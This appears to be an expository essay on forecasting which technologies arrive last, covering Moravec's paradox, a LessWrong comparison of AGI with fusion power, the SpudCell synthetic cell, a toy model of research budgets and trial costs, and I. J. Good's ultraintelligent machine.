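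Narayanan found that nobody had tested Moravec's paradox empirically. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) summarises his view that the paradox is "more a statement of AI technologists' values than of fact". AI researchers pay most attention to tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

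Ignoring tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, can create a false correlation. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for machines. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is zero. If researchers overlook 20 of the tasks that are easy for both and 20 that are hard for both, the correlation among the remaining 60 is −0.67. *Humanity's First Exam* cannot show whether the pattern is real either, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that seemed easy for people and that some model got wrong.

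A fair test would use a list of tasks, including dull ones, that researchers fixed before they knew the results. This matters because a single choice can change the answer a lot, as a small example with rough dates shows.

| Task | Approximate age of the ability | Machine success |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | 1,500 years | 1997 |
| Proving a famous open conjecture | 2,500 years | 2026 |
| Multiplying long numbers | 4,000 years | 1950s |
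| Fluent conversation | At least 100,000 years | Early 2020s |
| Handling household objects | About 60 million years | Not yet reliable |
| Recognising objects by sight | About 500 million years | 2010s |

A rank correlation compares two orderings. Here it is 1 if the older abilities always came later for machines and 0 if there is no overall relationship. For these six tasks it is 0.31. Replacing the conjecture with first-year calculus problems, which people have solved for about 350 years and a program could solve in 1961, raises it to 0.66. Both lists look reasonable, so someone who wanted to make a point could choose the one that supports it.

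Researchers would also have to decide how to assign each task an evolutionary age. Reading a clock, for example, requires eyes, which evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, and a skill that is a few centuries old. Researchers could date a task by the newest ability it requires.

Finally, each task would need a date of machine success, judged by the same standard for every task, because today's best models might pass a vision test that requires one correct answer and fail one that requires sixteen in a row. Tasks machines have not yet mastered should stay on the list as "later than today", since removing them would leave out the hardest cases.

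Six tasks are far too few. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 independent tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level. If it were 0.3, they would need about 85. They should also record how much training data each task had and how quickly a computer could check the answers. They could then test whether evolutionary age still makes a difference among tasks with similar amounts of data and similar checking speeds.

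## Arguments about which achievement will come last

Some forecasters compare two unfinished projects and ask which is closer to completion, rather than ranking abilities by evolutionary age. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares commercial fusion power with human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The author expected fusion to take at least 15 more years and mentioned ITER's 2035 target, so the essay probably dates from 2020 or 2021.

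### Fusion against AI

The author compares the two technologies on three points.

| | Fusion | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Scientists fully understand the physical laws | Nobody agrees on the rules that decide whether a system will work |
| Design | Scientists all agree that an existing blueprint will work | Most experts think existing designs will fail however large they get |
| Funding | A worldwide consortium has tens of billions of dollars | The largest projects cost tens of millions, and people often call them too expensive |

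From this evidence, the author concludes that AI is at least as far away as commercial fusion, and probably much further. The author also gives fusion less than a 50% chance of reaching "positive energy" by 2035.

In reply to critics, the author stressed that engineers know in detail what a fusion reactor requires, and that it is still at least 15 years away. That is a good reason to expect a long wait for fusion, because the known steps will take at least a certain amount of time. But not knowing what AI requires is a reason to be unsure when it will arrive, rather than to expect it late. Suppose a forecaster thinks that fusion will take exactly 25 years and AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 100. On average, the forecaster expects AI to take twice as long as fusion, but still gives it a one in four chance of coming first.

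One critic denied that scientists agree on how to design a fusion reactor, at least one that produces "practically-useful energy". The author answered that about 99 percent of people who have studied fusion think a tokamak can pass Q = 1. Both could be right, since a machine can pass Q = 1 and still be useless as a power station. Experts still disagree about power stations. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems has published papers that it says "confirm" its planned ARC plant would produce more electricity than it uses. Some researchers replied that only results from a working reactor can validate the predictions.

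The same critic thought the funding figures showed only that fusion had been more popular with politicians and the public, who are poor judges of a technology. The critic also called the comparison unfair because it sets the cost of building ITER against the cost of training a single AI model. A fairer figure for AI would be the total its researchers spend on processors during ITER's construction. The critic is right about the comparison, but funding matters even when the people who provide it are poor judges, because it pays for the work.

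Another commenter argued that AI should come first because experts keep underestimating how long fusion will take and overestimating how long AI will take. Someone replied that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Each is right about a different period. In the 1970s Moravec predicted a date for AI that was far too early, while the date Cotra predicted in 2020 now looks far too late. If experts' errors can change direction within one field, forecasters cannot assume that future errors will run the same way as past ones.

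Well-understood projects can also stall. One commenter cited the Breitspurbahn, a railway Hitler planned with rails three metres apart, about twice the usual width. It needed no dramatic new technology, yet nobody built it, whereas people have since landed on the Moon and made smartphones. The plan ended because the regime behind it fell, which is unusual for a project, so ITER, with its long delays, is a better example.

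The next objection was that fusion had been easy for about 70 years and only controlled fusion was hard. The commenter thought AI would be more like a bomb than a reactor, because once built, it would keep going without delicate adjustment. A trained program does not stop the way a plasma does when it touches a wall. But most people who want AI want it to do particular things reliably, and if that is part of the task, AI needs control too.

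The same commenter also argued for the other side, pointing out that nature has run long-lasting fusion reactions for billions of years all over the universe, while nobody has observed intelligence anywhere but on Earth. But rarity in nature doesn't show how hard a task is for engineers. Fission is much rarer in nature than fusion, yet engineers mastered it first.

### The forecast in December 2026

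Neither fusion power nor human-level AI has arrived by the essay's standard. nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026), an extract from the Financial Times, reports that no fusion experiment has produced more electricity than its facility consumes. It quotes Alain Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, as saying that connecting a fusion plant to the grid "will never happen" in the next five to ten years. But according to Gibney, several companies promise commercial plants by the early 2030s. If Becoulet is right, the essay's ranking can be correct only if human-level AI takes until at least 2031, and perhaps past 2036.

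The prediction about "positive energy" has a mixed result. The author used the phrase to mean Q above 1, which the National Ignition Facility achieved in December 2022, about twelve years before the deadline. If the author meant ITER alone, the doubt was justified, because ITER will not run on its full fuel until 2039.

The reasons for the ranking have held up worse than the ranking itself. Neural networks of the same general kind have kept improving as they grew, although much of the improvement came from new training methods. AI projects are also no longer small. The largest AI data centre operating in May 2026 had as much computing capacity as 760,000 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $19 billion at roughly $25,000 each, close to the estimated cost of building ITER. The author is still right that nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to the physics of fusion, but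 AI has advanced quickly without one.

### Machines the size of a cell

Besides fusion and AI, another candidate for last place is tiny machines that could copy themselves and manufacture things, as cells do. The commenter who had suggested fusion as a test case brought them up in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay on birds and brains. Chip-making and biotechnology already let engineers build very small objects in chosen patterns, but the commenter doubted that much better tools would be enough. Even if engineers could make a cubic millimetre of matter with every atom exactly in place, the commenter was not sure how much of the problem this would solve.

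The difficulty is that someone would have to tell the tool where to put the atoms. A bacterium contains roughly 10¹¹ of them. If a designer had only two choices for each atom in a machine of that size, there would be 2 to the power of 10¹¹ possible machines, a number with about 30 billion digits. Nearly all of them would do nothing. A working machine would have to take in raw materials, make all of its own parts, including the parts that do the making, and then separate into two complete machines.

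Surplus engine power let crude aircraft fly, but a perfect atomic printer would not make a crude self-copying machine work. Although the printer would make each test cheap and accurate, a machine with a wrongly designed part would still fail however precisely it was made.

Living cells weaken this argument because they are finished designs that engineers could copy. Some bacteria survive deep freezing, which suggests that the right arrangement of molecules is enough to restart a cell. Someone with a perfect scanner and printer could therefore print a working bacterium without understanding it. But anyone who has a bacterium to scan can get more by feeding it sugar. The argument is strongest for machines that work differently from known cells, because engineers would have nothing to copy.

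One of the two main ways biologists have tried to build a cell from existing life is to make a genome and put it into a living cell. JCVI's *First Self-Replicating Synthetic Bacterial Cell* describes how a team spent about 15 years learning to do this. The team assembled a bacterial genome of 1.08 million letters from bottled chemicals and started it up inside a cell of a related species. The resulting cell, announced in 2010, could reproduce by itself, but the membrane, ribosomes and other machinery that read the new genome came from the host cell.

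The other way is to assemble everything from non-living parts. *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) called a chemical system that could replicate and evolve using only small nutrient molecules "now conceivable". By 2025, some laboratories had made membranes that divided, and others had copied DNA inside artificial cells. According to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*, nobody had linked the two so that DNA controlled growth and division.

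SpudCell did that in July 2026. The team at the University of Minnesota adapted a DNA-copying system from other laboratories to work with a commercial pack of 36 enzymes that read genes and make proteins. The genome is about a fiftieth the size of an average bacterium's (Guenot, 2026, *Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab*). Quanta Magazine reports that division was the hardest part, because a natural cell uses an internal skeleton of protein fibres that nobody could get to work in an artificial one. Kate Adamala, who leads the project, left the skeleton out. She had read that proteins crowding onto a membrane can bend it, and she modified a membrane protein until the crowding split the cell in two.

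Her solution is a small example of engineers doing without a complicated natural mechanism, but it has drawbacks. Adamala says the cells waste a lot of time and energy attracting the proteins, and she expects to need a skeleton eventually. Youmshajekian explains that the genome consists of several separate pieces of DNA, so a daughter cell can miss some of them. After five rounds of division, 30 percent of the cells still have a full set. If the same proportion is lost in each round, about 79 percent keep a full set each time, and fewer than one in a hundred would have one after 20 rounds.

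SpudCell cannot yet improve itself by evolution either. The team made genetic variants by hand, and those that grew larger left more daughter cells and became more common. But the enzyme that copies the DNA is too accurate to introduce useful variants. If the team finds a less accurate enzyme that does not ruin the genome, evolution could take over some of the search for better designs.

Adamala compares a modern cell to a Boeing Dreamliner and SpudCell to "a Wright flyer". The comparison is generous to SpudCell, because the Wrights' aircraft, though poor, flew with everything it needed on board, while SpudCell needs deliveries of ribosomes to keep going. Progress Educational Trust's *Synthetic cell feeds grows and divides* includes a more modest description of SpudCell as slower and less robust than a natural cell at most of its functions.

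### What a ranking has to assume

Anyone who expects fusion, AI and artificial cells to arrive in order of difficulty is making several assumptions. The standards of success must be equally strict, and people must want and pursue each result about equally. Trials must be about equally fast and cheap, and increasing scale must make up for missing insight equally well in each field. Success at one task must also not change how long the others take.

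The choice of standard can decide the ranking on its own.

| Task | A low standard, and when someone met it | A high standard that nobody has met |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Explode a hydrogen bomb, 1952 | Sell electricity at a profit |
| AI | Beat the world chess champion, 1997 | Match people across nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial cell | Grow and divide about five times with supplied ribosomes, 2026 | Reproduce indefinitely on simple nutrients |

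Fusion met its low standard 45 years before AI did. If the standards are laboratory gain for fusion and fluent conversation for AI, both were met in the early 2020s. The high standards are not equally strict either, because only the one for fusion includes a price. A fusion plant whose electricity cost ten times the market rate would not meet it, but an AI system that did everything people can do at ten times their wages would still count as human-level.

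Effort is hard to compare between whole fields. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI* in January 2024, said in the discussion of the post that AI probably had more private investment and fusion more public investment, but that many of the figures were not available. He therefore compared the leading start-up in each field. The original version of the post found that the two companies had grown in surprisingly similar ways, with OpenAI founded two to three years earlier. However, they may not be typical of their fields, and OpenAI was already selling products.

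Success also attracts more effort. A commenter on Heninger's *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025) said that AI shifted from cooperation to intense competition with GPT-3, the 2020 language model that convinced many people that AI was working. Investors seem to be gaining confidence in fusion too. According to nuclear-news, private fusion companies raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025. Forecasts based on constant budgets are therefore likely to be wrong for both fields.

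AI and fusion research differ even more in how long trials take than in their budgets. AI researchers can test an idea on a small network within hours or days, though the largest training runs take months. Fusion researchers can learn a lot from repeated shots on one machine, but they have to build a new kind of machine to test it. Trabish (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* that SPARC was "about 80% complete" in August, roughly five years after construction began.

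### How a harder task can arrive first

A small model with invented numbers shows how much budgets and trials matter. The time a task takes is the work it needs divided by the work people do per year:

years = trials needed / trials per year,

where the number of trials per year is the annual budget divided by the cost of a trial. Suppose the easier task needs 100 trials at $1 billion each, and its budget stays at $2.5 billion a year. That pays for 2.5 trials a year, so the task takes 40 years. The harder task needs 1,000 trials, ten times as many, but each costs only $10 million. It starts with a budget of $100 million a year, or ten trials, and would take 100 years if that never changed.

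Now let the harder task's budget grow by 20 percent a year. If people make r trials in the first year and the number grows by a fraction g each year, they will have made r((1 + g)ⁿ − 1)/g trials after n years. A task that needs W trials therefore takes

n = ln(1 + gW/r) / ln(1 + g).

With W = 1,000, r = 10 and g = 0.2, this is ln 21 / ln 1.2, or about 17 years. The harder task is achieved 23 years before the easier one.

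| Assumption | Years until success |
|---|---|
| Easier task, steady budget | 40 |
| Harder task, cheap trials but a steady budget | 100 |
| Harder task, growing budget but trials at $1 billion each | 42 |
| Harder task, cheap trials and a growing budget | 17 |
| The same, but the budget stops growing after ten years | 24 |
| Easier task, with its budget also growing 20 percent a year | 12 |

In this example, the harder task is achieved first only if it has both cheap trials and a growing budget. It comes 60 years after the easier task if its trials are cheap but its budget is steady, and two years after if its budget grows but its trials are expensive. Even with both advantages, it loses its lead if the easier task's budget grows at the same rate, which is why the recent rise in fusion investment matters.

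A growing budget also makes mistakes about difficulty less serious. If the harder task needed 10,000 trials instead of 1,000, it would be achieved 900 years later under a steady budget, but only about 12 years later under a budget growing 20 percent a year. A forecaster who expects fast growth should therefore worry more about whether it will last than about the exact number of trials.

People can't run trials at the same time if each one depends on the result of the last, but the model assumes that they can run as many at once as they can afford. If a hundred fusion machines each took five years, and each design was based on the results of the one before, they would take 500 years however much money was available. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* likewise says of AI research that "sequential progress can barely be sped up with more bodies".

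It also counts every trial as equally useful, though some searches may be in the wrong place. Kokotajlo argued that more computing makes AI easier partly because computers can automate the search for missing ideas. AI systems run on computers and many of their abilities can be tested automatically, so more computing allows more trials. An atomic printer could also speed up trials of self-copying machines, but nobody knows how to set up an automatic search that would find a working one. The commenter who raised that example thought a truly open-ended search for AI designs would also take an enormous amount of computing.

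*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* goes further and predicts that a giant artificial evolution, started without new ideas, would produce "basically nothing". The organisms in it would not get far beyond the abilities its programmers had built in. More computing might overcome this, but how much more is unknown. In the model, a lack of insight means the number of trials needed is far larger than anyone thinks, and a new idea could suddenly reduce it.

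### Good's last invention

The assumption that the tasks are independent fails most clearly for AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design better ones. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

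If Good is right, the other dates in a ranking depend on the date for AI. Suppose the harder task in the model is building Good's machine, and this takes 17 years. By then engineers have made about 42 of the 100 trials the easier task needs. If the machine makes the remaining trials ten times cheaper, the easier task is finished after 19 years instead of 40. If the machine only finds designs that halve the number of trials still needed, the easier task is finished after 28 years. The easier task still comes second, but a forecaster who treated the two tasks as independent would predict its completion 12 to 21 years too late.

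Good's machine would be more capable than human-level AI, since it has to surpass the cleverest person at everything. Weaker systems can still speed up other work, so that work probably comes to depend on AI gradually, starting before Good's machine exists. AI already produces new mathematics, for example, and computer-designed proteins could help people who build cells.

Even an ultraintelligent machine might have to wait for experiments and construction. Suppose a fusion plant needs 8 more years of design and analysis, then 12 years of construction and of testing materials under neutron bombardment. A machine that did the design and analysis a hundred times faster would reduce the total from 20 years to just over 12. It could save more time by finding a design that was quicker to build or needed fewer tests, but nobody can say in advance whether one exists.

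AI can also affect fusion by attracting investment. At the groundbreaking for Pacific Fusion's site in New Mexico, according to nuclear-news, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that if fusion supplied most of America's electricity, "it solves all the problems" that AI's demand for energy creates. Schmidt has invested in the company, so he has a reason to be enthusiastic. But if AI makes electricity scarcer and more valuable, other investors will also have a reason to fund fusion, long before AI can design a reactor.

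Good's argument therefore implies that AI can come last only if people achieve fusion power and artificial cells without much help from it. If Good's machine comes first, any task still undone decades later is probably delayed by something other than a shortage of ideas, such as slow construction, long experiments or the lack of a customer.
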